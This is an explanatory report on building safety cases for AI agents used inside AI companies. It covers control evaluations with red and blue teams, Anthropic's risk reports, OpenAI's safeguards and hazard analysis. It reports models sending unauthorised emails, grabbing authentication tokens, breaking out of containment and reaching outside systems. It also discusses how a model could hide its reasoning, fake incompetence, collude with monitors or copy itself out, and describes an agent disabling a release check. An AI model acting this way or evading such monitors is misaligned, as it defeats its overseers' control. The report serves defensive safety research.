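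Control measures can also fail the test, and the blue team then learns what to repair. If the imaginary company had stopped after the first design, it would have deployed its agent with inadequate monitoring. When a well-funded and well-motivated team looks for a weakness and finds none, Shah and colleagues count that as some evidence that the measures are robust.

Much of the method comes from computer security, where companies already limit what each employee can access and record what they do. Shah and colleagues think a company can restrict an AI agent far more tightly than a person, because the agent does a narrower range of tasks. For example, an agent that only prepares datasets does not need the broad access that a human engineer does.

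A developer can still add evidence about the model's intentions. In the example, the company puts the agent in 1,000 realistic situations that would tempt a badly intentioned system, and the agent behaves well in 99.9% of them. Balesni and colleagues use this result to support the control argument, but would not rest the safety case on it alone. This seems right, because the company still has its control measures if the evidence about intentions turns out to be worthless.

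### Weak red teams, colluding monitors and other limits

The argument depends most on Goal 5, and Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to demonstrate it. They gave reasons why the goal was plausible in 2024. The red team can learn from a failed attack and try again, whereas a real agent that fails will probably get caught. The red team also knows the company's security procedures, has tools that the agent lacks, and can get help from weaker AI models that the company trusts.

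These advantages depend on the deployment. If the control measures only block a suspicious action without anyone investigating it, the agent can keep trying too. The red team's inside knowledge is less of an advantage when the agent can read the company's code and internal messages, as it can in the authors' example. The authors recommend keeping the details of the control measures secret from the agent, which is harder when agents write much of the company's software. They are also unsure whether any red team could satisfy Goal 5 for a sufficiently capable system.

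A red team may also not try hard enough to find the worst flaw if its members want the launch to go ahead. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying them partly for the flaws they find, giving them no shares in the developer, or bringing in outsiders. The blue team may be tempted to defend only against the attacks it has already seen. One remedy is to withhold the details of successful attacks from it. Balesni and colleagues say that getting these incentives right is an open problem and that nobody has extensively tested the contest between the teams in practice.

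Collusion is a problem because monitors powerful enough to understand a capable agent may be untrustworthy for the same reasons as the agent. A company can use weaker models that it trusts, but these may miss what a stronger agent is doing. Or it can use stronger models and assume that they are hostile too, so the red team controls both the monitors and the agent. This makes the test harder to pass, and the second set of measures in the example fails for this reason.

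The third set passes only because the red team may not train its attacks against one component of the monitoring. The paper argues that with such training the red team would always win, and the test would reject even good measures. It relies instead on a separate test of that component and on evidence that the agent lacks the skill to evade it, but notes that nobody had yet validated such a component in this way. The argument therefore no longer assumes the worst about the agent. It rests partly on the agent's inability, and the company had turned to control to avoid relying on that.

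Even a strong red team can only report on the attacks it tried. Shah and colleagues say that stress tests are better at finding weaknesses than at giving guarantees, and cite an example from 2018. Researchers had published several defences against attacks that fool image-recognition software, many of which relied on an effect called obfuscated gradients. Within a few months, another team completely defeated six of seven defences that relied on this effect and partly defeated the seventh. A control evaluation run before the better attacks existed would have had the same trouble with Goal 6.

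The argument also covers only agents that remain under the control measures. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without any monitoring, so Balesni and colleagues assume the weights are protected against theft. This assumption needs evidence from security specialists, which a control evaluation does not provide.

Both groups expected the approach to work only for a limited time. Shah and colleagues thought inability and control arguments would probably be insufficient for highly capable systems, and that the alternatives all needed substantial further research. Buhl and colleagues had pointed out in October 2024 that control arguments still lacked well-established methods and had not been stress-tested in the real world. They added that developers would rely on these arguments only once their models were more dangerous, when mistakes would do more harm.

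Control measures have since become more common. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats automated monitoring, human audits of a minority of cases and restricted environments for at least some agents as a reasonable baseline for internal deployment, though it does not claim that every developer has all of them. Written safety cases based on control have been slower to appear. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 but based it on the model's inability to scheme, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes, and outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment.

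## What AI developers have published about their internal agents

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, and is the closest thing to a safety case that AI companies now issue. Anthropic has published a series of them since October 2025. OpenAI instead published guidelines in September 2026 for the safety documentation that a training run should have, and in November it described the safeguards around its models.

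### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic wrote its first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations that might come later. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, would call for this kind of argument once a model became good enough at AI research. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4 was not, and no decision under the policy depended on the report's result.

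The report assesses sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone tells it to.
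3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Claims 1 and 2 are inability arguments, and Claim 3 is a trustworthiness argument. Control measures appeared at a lower level of the argument, where Anthropic listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. For each pathway, it stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, the model's goals, the company's capacity to detect and respond, and factors specific to that pathway. It called its monitoring and security "incomplete but nontrivial".

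Part of the evidence for Claim 2 came from SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task to finish without a monitor noticing. With extended reasoning on, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, a model had to sabotage its work rarely enough to escape spot checks. Opus 4 did extremely badly in the conditions most like real use, but it was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work were obviously different. Anthropic was not confident that it had got the model's best performance in any of these tests.

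After each claim in the report, Anthropic considered whether deliberate deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. This is a search for undercutting defeaters, though Anthropic did not use the term. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 was pretending to be unreliable, because it had trained hard for reliability and because its models had improved gradually. A hidden ability would have required a sudden jump from real incompetence to skill at faking incompetence. Anthropic also disclosed a weakness in the evidence for Claim 2. Training had put some pressure on the model's written reasoning, which may have discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there.

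Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", though its staff could not agree on a precise probability. They were more confident in this conclusion for pathways that need long, reliable, hidden work than for harm from a single action. Anthropic also limited the scope of the argument, as a rail supplier does when it attaches conditions to a safety case. The conclusion extended to Opus 4.1 but not to the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Both newer models had begun to show signs of recognising tests while METR, an independent evaluator, was still reviewing the report.

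### From "very low" to "low"

By February 2026 Anthropic was no longer writing sabotage risk reports just for practice. It prepared one on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with its policy, and planned to publish it shortly after launching the model. Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In rare cases Opus 4.6 had sent emails without authorisation to get a task done, and during an internal pilot it had aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to other systems. Anthropic attributed this to the model trying to finish its task by any means.

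The news site SOFX listed the report's eight pathways to catastrophe. The list does not include the pilot's ninth pathway, in which the model harms its developer by leaking confidential information. Anthropic had said this was the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest from direct catastrophe.

In the same month, Anthropic published a company-wide document, its *Risk Report* (2026) for February. Its argument about sabotage begins with reasons to expect models to behave well, such as experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and then presents the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. The pilot had instead begun with what the model could not do. In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks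 low.

Anthropic's next report changed the risk rating from "very low" to "low". It was published on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new rating indicates that the risk increased but not by how much. It could have doubled or become a hundred times greater.

The August report mainly covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so nearly all of the argument about that model concerns internal deployment.

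### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 replaces the term "sabotage" with a broader one, "misalignment". According to the definition, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave). The definition excludes honest mistakes.

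Anthropic then sorts misalignment into three kinds. *Known* misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be *pervasive*, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

This resembles the three factors that Balesni and colleagues multiplied. A pure control argument would rely only on the last factor, but Anthropic uses eight claims to try to show that the others are small as well. The label after each claim shows what it mainly rests on.

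1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities. (Limited covert ability.)
2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about does little expected harm. (Evidence about alignment.)
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely. (Evidence about alignment.)
4. Severe, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic has missed does little expected harm. (Evidence about alignment, and some limits on ability.)
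5. Anthropic would probably head off a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. (Monitoring and blocking.)
6. It is somewhat likely to head off a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment that it has missed. (Monitoring and blocking.)
7. The list of threats is good enough. (Judgement.)
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low. (Difficulty and lack of motive.)

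Anthropic no longer makes the pilot's claim that the model is bad at complex work. By August, its agents were writing most of its code. The remaining inability argument is mostly Claim 1, that the agents cannot do harmful things *secretly*. Claim 4 also relies on a model having to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic thinks current models still cannot do.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four sub-claims, which concern experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers tried to make models misaligned on purpose, the way Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and Model 2, and its alignment assessment of them. Anthropic says that each makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". That inference is fair if the four lines of evidence could fail only for separate reasons, but two of them could fail for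 the same reason. A model able to hide its goals would make the alignment assessment unreliable, and an earlier model with the same ability would have made the evidence from experience unreliable too.

### What depends on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and limit it. The evidence that Mythos 5 and Model 2 lack these capabilities comes from tests in which the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions.

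Much of the rest of the argument relies on searches that found nothing. Those results are good evidence if a model cannot hide what it is doing, but almost worthless if it can. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence, since a model with covert abilities might also recognise the tests. Like the pilot, the August report discloses that training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which is a problem because that reasoning is one of the main things being searched.

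Even the monitoring argument depends on Claim 1. For harms that Anthropic could reverse, the argument in Claim 5 has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of those would happen where monitors are watching, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then deal with the problem. If there are 100 independent attempts and each has a 5% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. This is a much easier standard than a control evaluation sets, because the monitors can miss 99 attempts. But the attempts come from copies of the same model, and if that model misbehaves only where nobody is watching, more attempts don't make detection more likely. The calculation therefore assumes that the model is bad at choosing when to misbehave, which is part of Claim 1.

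Catching one attempt in a hundred also doesn't help if an earlier attempt has already done permanent damage. Anthropic therefore makes a separate argument about irreversible harm. It considers the most likely routes to be a model copying itself out of the company and a hidden, unauthorised copy running inside it, and expects to notice and stop either one before a catastrophe. Mowshowitz was unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping, or that it could contain the damage afterwards.

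An appendix describes the measures. Some of the monitoring is done by reviewing transcripts after the event, which suits threats that develop slowly. Measures that act beforehand include security for the model's weights, closed-off environments, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that block some actions by internal agents. Anthropic evaluated its automated monitoring and lists the monitoring's limitations. Elsewhere, the report discloses that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had at one point run without monitoring. That would make Goal 10 in the previous section's GSN outline false, whatever the results of the control evaluation.

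Evidence about detection got somewhat worse after publication. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

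These were tests, so they do not show how well Anthropic monitors agents doing ordinary work. The final search was also very thorough. But a model that had been told it was in a simulation had little reason to hide its actions, and months still passed before anyone noticed. This makes it hard to be confident that Anthropic would promptly notice a model that was hiding its actions.

### Threats that are not on the list

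Claim 7 corresponds to the GSN outline's assumption that the list of ways to cause harm is complete. Anthropic deserves credit for defending this as a claim rather than assuming it. It mostly argues that its staff thought hard about the possibilities and have an answer to each of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz objects that having answers to the eight threats Anthropic prepared for is little evidence about a ninth that it has not thought of.

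Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* offers a candidate for the ninth. A model may start out harmless and pick up an ambitious long-term goal while working, for instance from text that several agents share. It may then pass the goal on to other agents, because more agents pursuing it make success more likely. Redwood considers this quite unlikely with current models, but thinks it is the most plausible way for them to become consistently hostile. If it did happen, the alignment assessment could have been accurate when Anthropic ran it but no longer hold. Control measures would be less affected, because a monitor checks what the agent is doing now, though a control evaluation would have to include agents that influence one another.

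### Stated limitations and the decision to begin internal use

The August report lists four limitations. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. They may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

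All four are defeaters that challenge the evidence for Claims 1, 3 and 4. Anthropic does not try to defeat them completely. Taken at face value, its claims would put the risk on the eight pathways at "very low", but it settled on "low" because it had become less certain. That is an honest way to treat residual doubt, but Bloomfield and Rushby would also want each doubt attached to the claim it threatens, so that a reader could tell which one to worry about when new evidence arrived.

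The report also describes a review before internal deployment. For an internal agent, this review matters more than the publication date because someone can still stop the deployment at that point. The published report covers models that staff had already been using, so it cannot serve as permission to deploy them. Anthropic's internal review corresponds to the early versions of a British nuclear safety case, and the document that outsiders can read comes later. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October, working only from the report itself (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

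### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. During a run, agents take huge numbers of actions with no person watching each one, and the model has not yet finished its safety training.

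The documentation should cover three kinds of safeguard, according to the Chinese financial journalist Bu Shuqing in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The first is the training itself. Teams should check the training data by machine and by hand, repair tasks that let a model score well by cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The second is containment, the closed-off environments in which agents run. OpenAI wants several layers of containment and continual attempts to break through them. Teams should also keep tamper-proof records of everything agents do in training, tests and internal deployment. The third is monitoring, which should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

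In the earlier GSN outline, Goal 12 depended on staff being willing to stop an agent that their colleagues were relying on. Automatic pausing addresses this weakness because the run stops if staff do nothing.

The guidelines also call for a dissent report by someone outside the team that wrote the documentation, who looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk separately. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, and this counts in their performance review. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can read the documentation, and auditors should have enough access to check that it is true. If someone finds a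 problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security vulnerability, a plan to pause all the affected runs should take effect at once.

The dissent report closely resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. OpenAI's attention to training data and tasks also partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' objection that AI safety cases start from a finished model. A case written to these guidelines would have to explain how the developer tried to avoid building a dangerous model, much as a rail supplier explains how it tried to avoid design mistakes.

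These are still guidelines. When OpenAI published them, it was putting them into practice internally and expected to revise them within weeks. They also apply to training runs. An agent that helps an employee with ordinary work and has access to the company's email and source code needs a different argument.

### What OpenAI says is in force

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, after one of its research models broke out of containment in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, an outside AI company. The document describes a safety review of the model and its safeguards before internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

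OpenAI relies on four layers of protection. It trains models to behave as intended, restricts which files, tools and networks they can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors behaviour so that staff can step in. If one layer fails, another is meant to prevent the harm, reduce it or raise the alarm.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet reliably prevent harm. Frontier training runs have no internet connection. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break the containment, and if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. This does not include the time staff take to decide to give the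 order. In September, monitoring detected an agent's unauthorised connection within 15 minutes and a person was looking at it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours.

When OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model leaves the closed environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Containment can do much less here, so the company relies more heavily on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Before internal deployment, the model has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easy it is to monitor. Some of these check for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and others replay past sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, to see how the model tends to behave. During internal deployment, OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models,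 with particular attention to data leaving the company. By default, employees using Codex must also run a tool that checks risky actions and refers them back to the user.

In July, OpenAI had described one test of such safeguards. After pausing internal use of a model that had misbehaved on long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, and staff regained limited access. This is the closest thing in these documents to a control evaluation of OpenAI's internal agents, but it was an easier test because the monitors were tested only on failures OpenAI already knew about, and no red team looked for new ones. OpenAI also gave no detection rate.

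It is also unclear how much of this binds OpenAI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses the risks covered by Californian and European law, applies to released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight.

### Set beside a goal-structured case

| Element | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, September and November 2026 |
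|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | Left to the case for each training run |
| Context | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2, up to 15 July | Research, internal deployment or external deployment |
| Strategy | Argue by kind of misalignment and by pathway | Combine alignment, containment, blocking and monitoring |
| Solutions | Alignment assessments, tests of covert ability and of monitors, experience with earlier models | Alignment tests, attacks on containment, replayed sessions |
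| Assumptions | The list of threats is good enough (argued in Claim 7) | No new problem has undermined the case; if one does, training pauses |
| Defeaters | Four stated limitations | A written dissent, which the training team must answer |

Anthropic's report is much closer to a safety case than OpenAI's documents are. It has a top claim, numbered sub-claims and evidence beneath them, and someone could quickly redraw most of it in GSN. The strategies would be harder to write, because an author has to explain why four findings of "unlikely" together justify "very unlikely", or why "low" is low enough. OpenAI has published the rules for writing a case and a description of the safeguards that a case could cite, but each team would have to supply the argument connecting the two. OpenAI's guidelines are more demanding on procedure, since they require a dissent and give each senior leader a veto.

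Neither company rests its argument on control alone. The part of Anthropic's report closest to a control-based safety case is Claim 6, which covers the case where the model is pervasively misaligned and Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. Mowshowitz disputes even that, because a company that had missed something so widespread would probably not have taken steps against it. The low overall rating therefore depends heavily on Claim 3 (that such a model is very unlikely to exist), which a control-based safety case could not use.

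A safety case can reasonably combine different grounds. Nuclear plants also have several layers of protection, and a developer with real evidence that its model is harmless should use it. But layers add much less safety if the same fault can defeat several of them at once. Anthropic's alignment evidence and its monitoring both depend on the model being bad at hiding its intentions. OpenAI tests how easy a model is to monitor partly because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. If a model learned not to write down such intentions, both the alignment evidence and the monitoring would be weaker.

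## Defining the system and finding its hazards

Anthropic's argument that its list of eight pathways is good enough depends mostly on its staff having thought hard about what could go wrong. Safety engineers also think hard, but they follow a written procedure, so a reader can see which possibilities the team considered and look for any it missed. The engineers also start before there is anything to test, and the hazards they find determine what the safety case must show.

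Bloomfield and Rushby set out the usual order of work for a system such as an autopilot. Engineers first describe its surroundings, including the aircraft, the weather, the pilots and the sensors with their typical faults. They write down what the autopilot should do, look for circumstances where this could cause harm, and set safety requirements to prevent or limit that harm. They have to check both that the requirements deal with every known hazard and that the autopilot meets the requirements. They repeat these steps several times because safeguards introduce new hazards. If the team adds a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, for example, it then has to consider how that system could fail.

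### Where the system ends

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises engineers to draw the system boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. A hazard is then a state of that system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. The plant's engineers can't control the wind or move the nearest town, so they treat both as surroundings and assume the worst.

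The developer of an internal agent controls the model, its tools and permissions, the monitors, the reviewers' rota and the project deadlines, so by Leveson and Thomas's rule all of these belong inside the system boundary. Many evaluations in effect draw the boundary around the model alone. Bloomfield and Rushby say that drawing the boundary too narrowly is a cause of failure in complex systems, and they give a boundary around just the "algorithm" as the AI example. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise recommends considering the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component.

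The choice of system boundary affects what counts as a hazard. A deceptive model is a problem in one component, so Leveson and Thomas would call it a possible cause of a hazard. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as an agent being able to change the company's live software while nobody is checking it. That state is dangerous whether the agent is deceptive, confused or following badly written instructions.

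### Listing failures and grading them

Aircraft engineers begin with a *functional hazard assessment*. They list what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on the runway. For each function, they ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it, if the function operated at the wrong moment, or if it went wrong without the crew knowing. They grade each outcome as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor, or having no effect on safety. They can do this before anyone has chosen the equipment, because the aircraft will need to slow down no matter what equipment it has.

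Thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to help an aircraft stop, show how a failure's severity grade determines the requirements for preventing it. If the reversers fail to open on landing, the crew can still use the wheel brakes, but if one opens in flight, the aircraft may crash, so the requirements for preventing that are much stricter. One protection is software that keeps the reversers shut until sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground.

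Chemical engineers often use a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant one section at a time and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to the intended flow, temperature or pressure. For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing protections. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does not use HAZOP for internal AI agents, on the grounds that it suits processes with well-defined parts and a clear intended behaviour. That objection is fair for the agent itself, but a queue of alerts has an intended flow, much as a pipe does, and a team that asked about "no alerts", "more alerts" and "late alerts" would find several problems.

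Severity is hard to grade when the worst outcome is the end of humanity. Feakins and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and note that any chance of an existential catastrophe would then seem to be an infinite risk. They answer with the British principle of reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This doesn't quite solve the problem, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. A developer has to put a finite value on the worst outcome or limit its probability, as aircraft engineers do.

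The probabilities can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* doesn't rank the hazards of internal agents, on the grounds that only developers have the incident and workload data to do so.

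### Unsafe instructions and missing feedback

Leveson and Thomas argue that a system can be unsafe even when none of its components has failed. Their example is a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and eventually hit a highway embankment. A functional hazard assessment might well have listed "reversers do not open on landing", but a team could have graded this as tolerable by assuming that the pilots would notice.

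Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to find problems like this one. The analyst draws the system as layers of controllers, which may be people, teams or machines. Each controller sends instructions, called control actions, to the layer below and gets feedback from it. Each controller also has a *process model*, its picture of what is happening below. In Moscow, the pilots' process model included open reversers. "Control" has a broader meaning here than in AI control and includes, for example, a manager assigning work.

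The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then invert each hazard to get a constraint.
2. Draw the controllers, their control actions and their feedback.
3. For each control action, ask whether it would be unsafe to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
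4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen. For example, the feedback may be late, the process model may be wrong, or the controller may have conflicting goals.

Leveson and Thomas, the main promoters of STPA, say that in every comparison it found everything older methods found and much more. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, recommends it to AI companies but thinks other systematic methods might reach similar results. He found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards.

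### The alert that nobody reads

Suppose an AI company has coding agents that change its live software. The loss to prevent is that the company no longer controls its codebase. One hazard is that an agent's change can go live while a serious alert about it is unread. Negating this hazard gives the constraint that no change may go live while such an alert is unread.

The part of the company that matters here has four layers:

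- The manager decides how many reviewers are on call, and sees how many alerts they close.
- The on-call reviewer reads alerts, and can stop an agent or reverse its changes.
- The monitor, which is another language model, checks what the agent does and sends alerts to the reviewer. It cannot stop the agent.
- The agent writes code and puts it into the live software.

The table applies the four questions in step 3 to two of the control actions.

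| Control action | Left out | Given when it does harm | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops an agent | The agent keeps working after a serious alert | The agent is halfway through moving a database, and stopping it corrupts the data | Other systems have already used the agent's code | The reviewer lets the agent resume before anyone has checked its other work |
| Manager adds reviewers | The number of agents doubles and the rota stays the same | Untrained reviewers close serious alerts | The reviewers start weeks after the new agents | The manager cuts the rota again after one quiet month |

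Suppose the reviewer can read 80 alerts a day and the monitor sends 60. The engineering teams then double their agents, and the monitor sends 120. The backlog grows by 40 a day, so after five days there are 200 unread alerts. If the reviewer takes them in order, a new alert waits two and a half days. The manager sees the number of closed alerts rise from 60 a day to 80, which looks like an improvement.

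An engineer asks an agent to speed up the company's slow release process. The agent finds that one check takes most of the time and turns it off. That check kept untested code out of the live software. The monitor correctly flags the change within minutes, but the reviewer doesn't open the alert until untested code has been running for two days. The agent was trying to help, the monitor worked, and the reviewer was reading alerts as fast as could be expected.

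The manager's figures were accurate but measured the wrong thing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists this problem among about 30 general scenarios from its own STPA of an internal coding agent. Other scenarios include signals buried in large amounts of routine data and decisions that come too late to be useful because the procedure is slow. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives another example without hostile intent, in which people oversee an AI agent that searches chats for bomb threats. These overseers may take an inadequate agent out of service too late, or put it back because they wrongly believe it is safe.

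The invented company could derive these safety requirements from the analysis:

- The manager must see the age of the oldest unread serious alert.
- The company must set a maximum number of alerts per reviewer, and pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the number goes above it.
- The release system must hold each change until the monitor has checked it, and until a person has read any serious alert about it.

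*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the workload limit and also recommends adding known bad outputs to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Holding each change until it is reviewed is the most important of the three requirements, because a backlog would then delay the agents' work without letting a dangerous change through. It would also depart from current practice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so the result may arrive after someone has merged the code.

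In the GSN outline for the training-data agent, Goal 11 was that monitoring, human review and shutdown would work as well all year as they did in the test. Meeting that goal depended mainly on how staff behave. Requirements like these would turn much of the goal into claims that the company can check against queue records and tests of the release system. Mylius describes how to build a whole safety case this way, with a claim for each loss, hazard, unsafe control action and cause, and evidence of the safeguards at the bottom.

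Outsiders can't easily tell how close real companies are to this situation. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a software developer who reported that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents, and another who described a backlog because the agents produced code faster than it could be reviewed. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and none at the highest severity. That is about seven a day, which a small team can read. At Anthropic, where people review only a tiny share of the transcripts that monitors flag, the bigger danger is that automated filtering discards a serious alert before it reaches a reviewer.

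### When someone has to overrule the research team

Mylius applied STPA to the control safety case sketch by AISI and Redwood Research, which concerns an agent that might smuggle confidential code out of the company. In one of his scenarios, the safety team detects an attempt but delays shutting the agent down because an important research project depends on it. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff have no authority to overrule the heads of research. The attempt then succeeds, and a better monitor would not have prevented this because the team had already detected the attempt.

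*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* looked for this kind of authority in what AI companies had published by June 2026. It found a named role that could approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no named role with the power to pause or restrict that use. The companies may have had such a role without disclosing it. OpenAI's September guidelines have since given several senior leaders a veto, but only over training runs.

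Finding problems like these doesn't have to take long. Mylius cites a pilot study of service reliability at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Designing for safety before there is a model

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases start from a finished model. The objection applies here too, because a company has already made most of the decisions about the model by the time it is deciding who may stop an agent. They point out that Clymer and colleagues explicitly focus on deployment decisions, whereas an assurance case should follow a system from its design until it goes out of service. The work they criticise also includes the AISI and Redwood sketch and the paper by Balesni and colleagues.

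Under this proposal, a safety case would cover choices such as whether to remove dangerous material from the training data, and whether to build a more capable model if people can't read its reasoning. Developers would keep a hazard log, a running record of the hazards they must address, and document what they did about each risk. A named "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

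Control-based cases partly answer this objection, because the blue team designs the safeguards and the safety case can cite its design decisions. But the blue team must build them around a finished model, and some safeguards depend heavily on how the company trained it. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning is less useful if training has taught the model to leave things out. Anthropic, for example, could only record the grading pressure on its models' reasoning as a weakness, because training was already over. Under the approach Feakins and colleagues recommend, the monitor's designers could have given the training team a requirement before training began.

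The blue team also discovers most of its hazards by losing to the red team. This finds real weaknesses, but mostly the kinds the red team looks for. For example, tests that each involve a few attacks and a fresh reviewer might never reveal the hazard of an overloaded reviewer.

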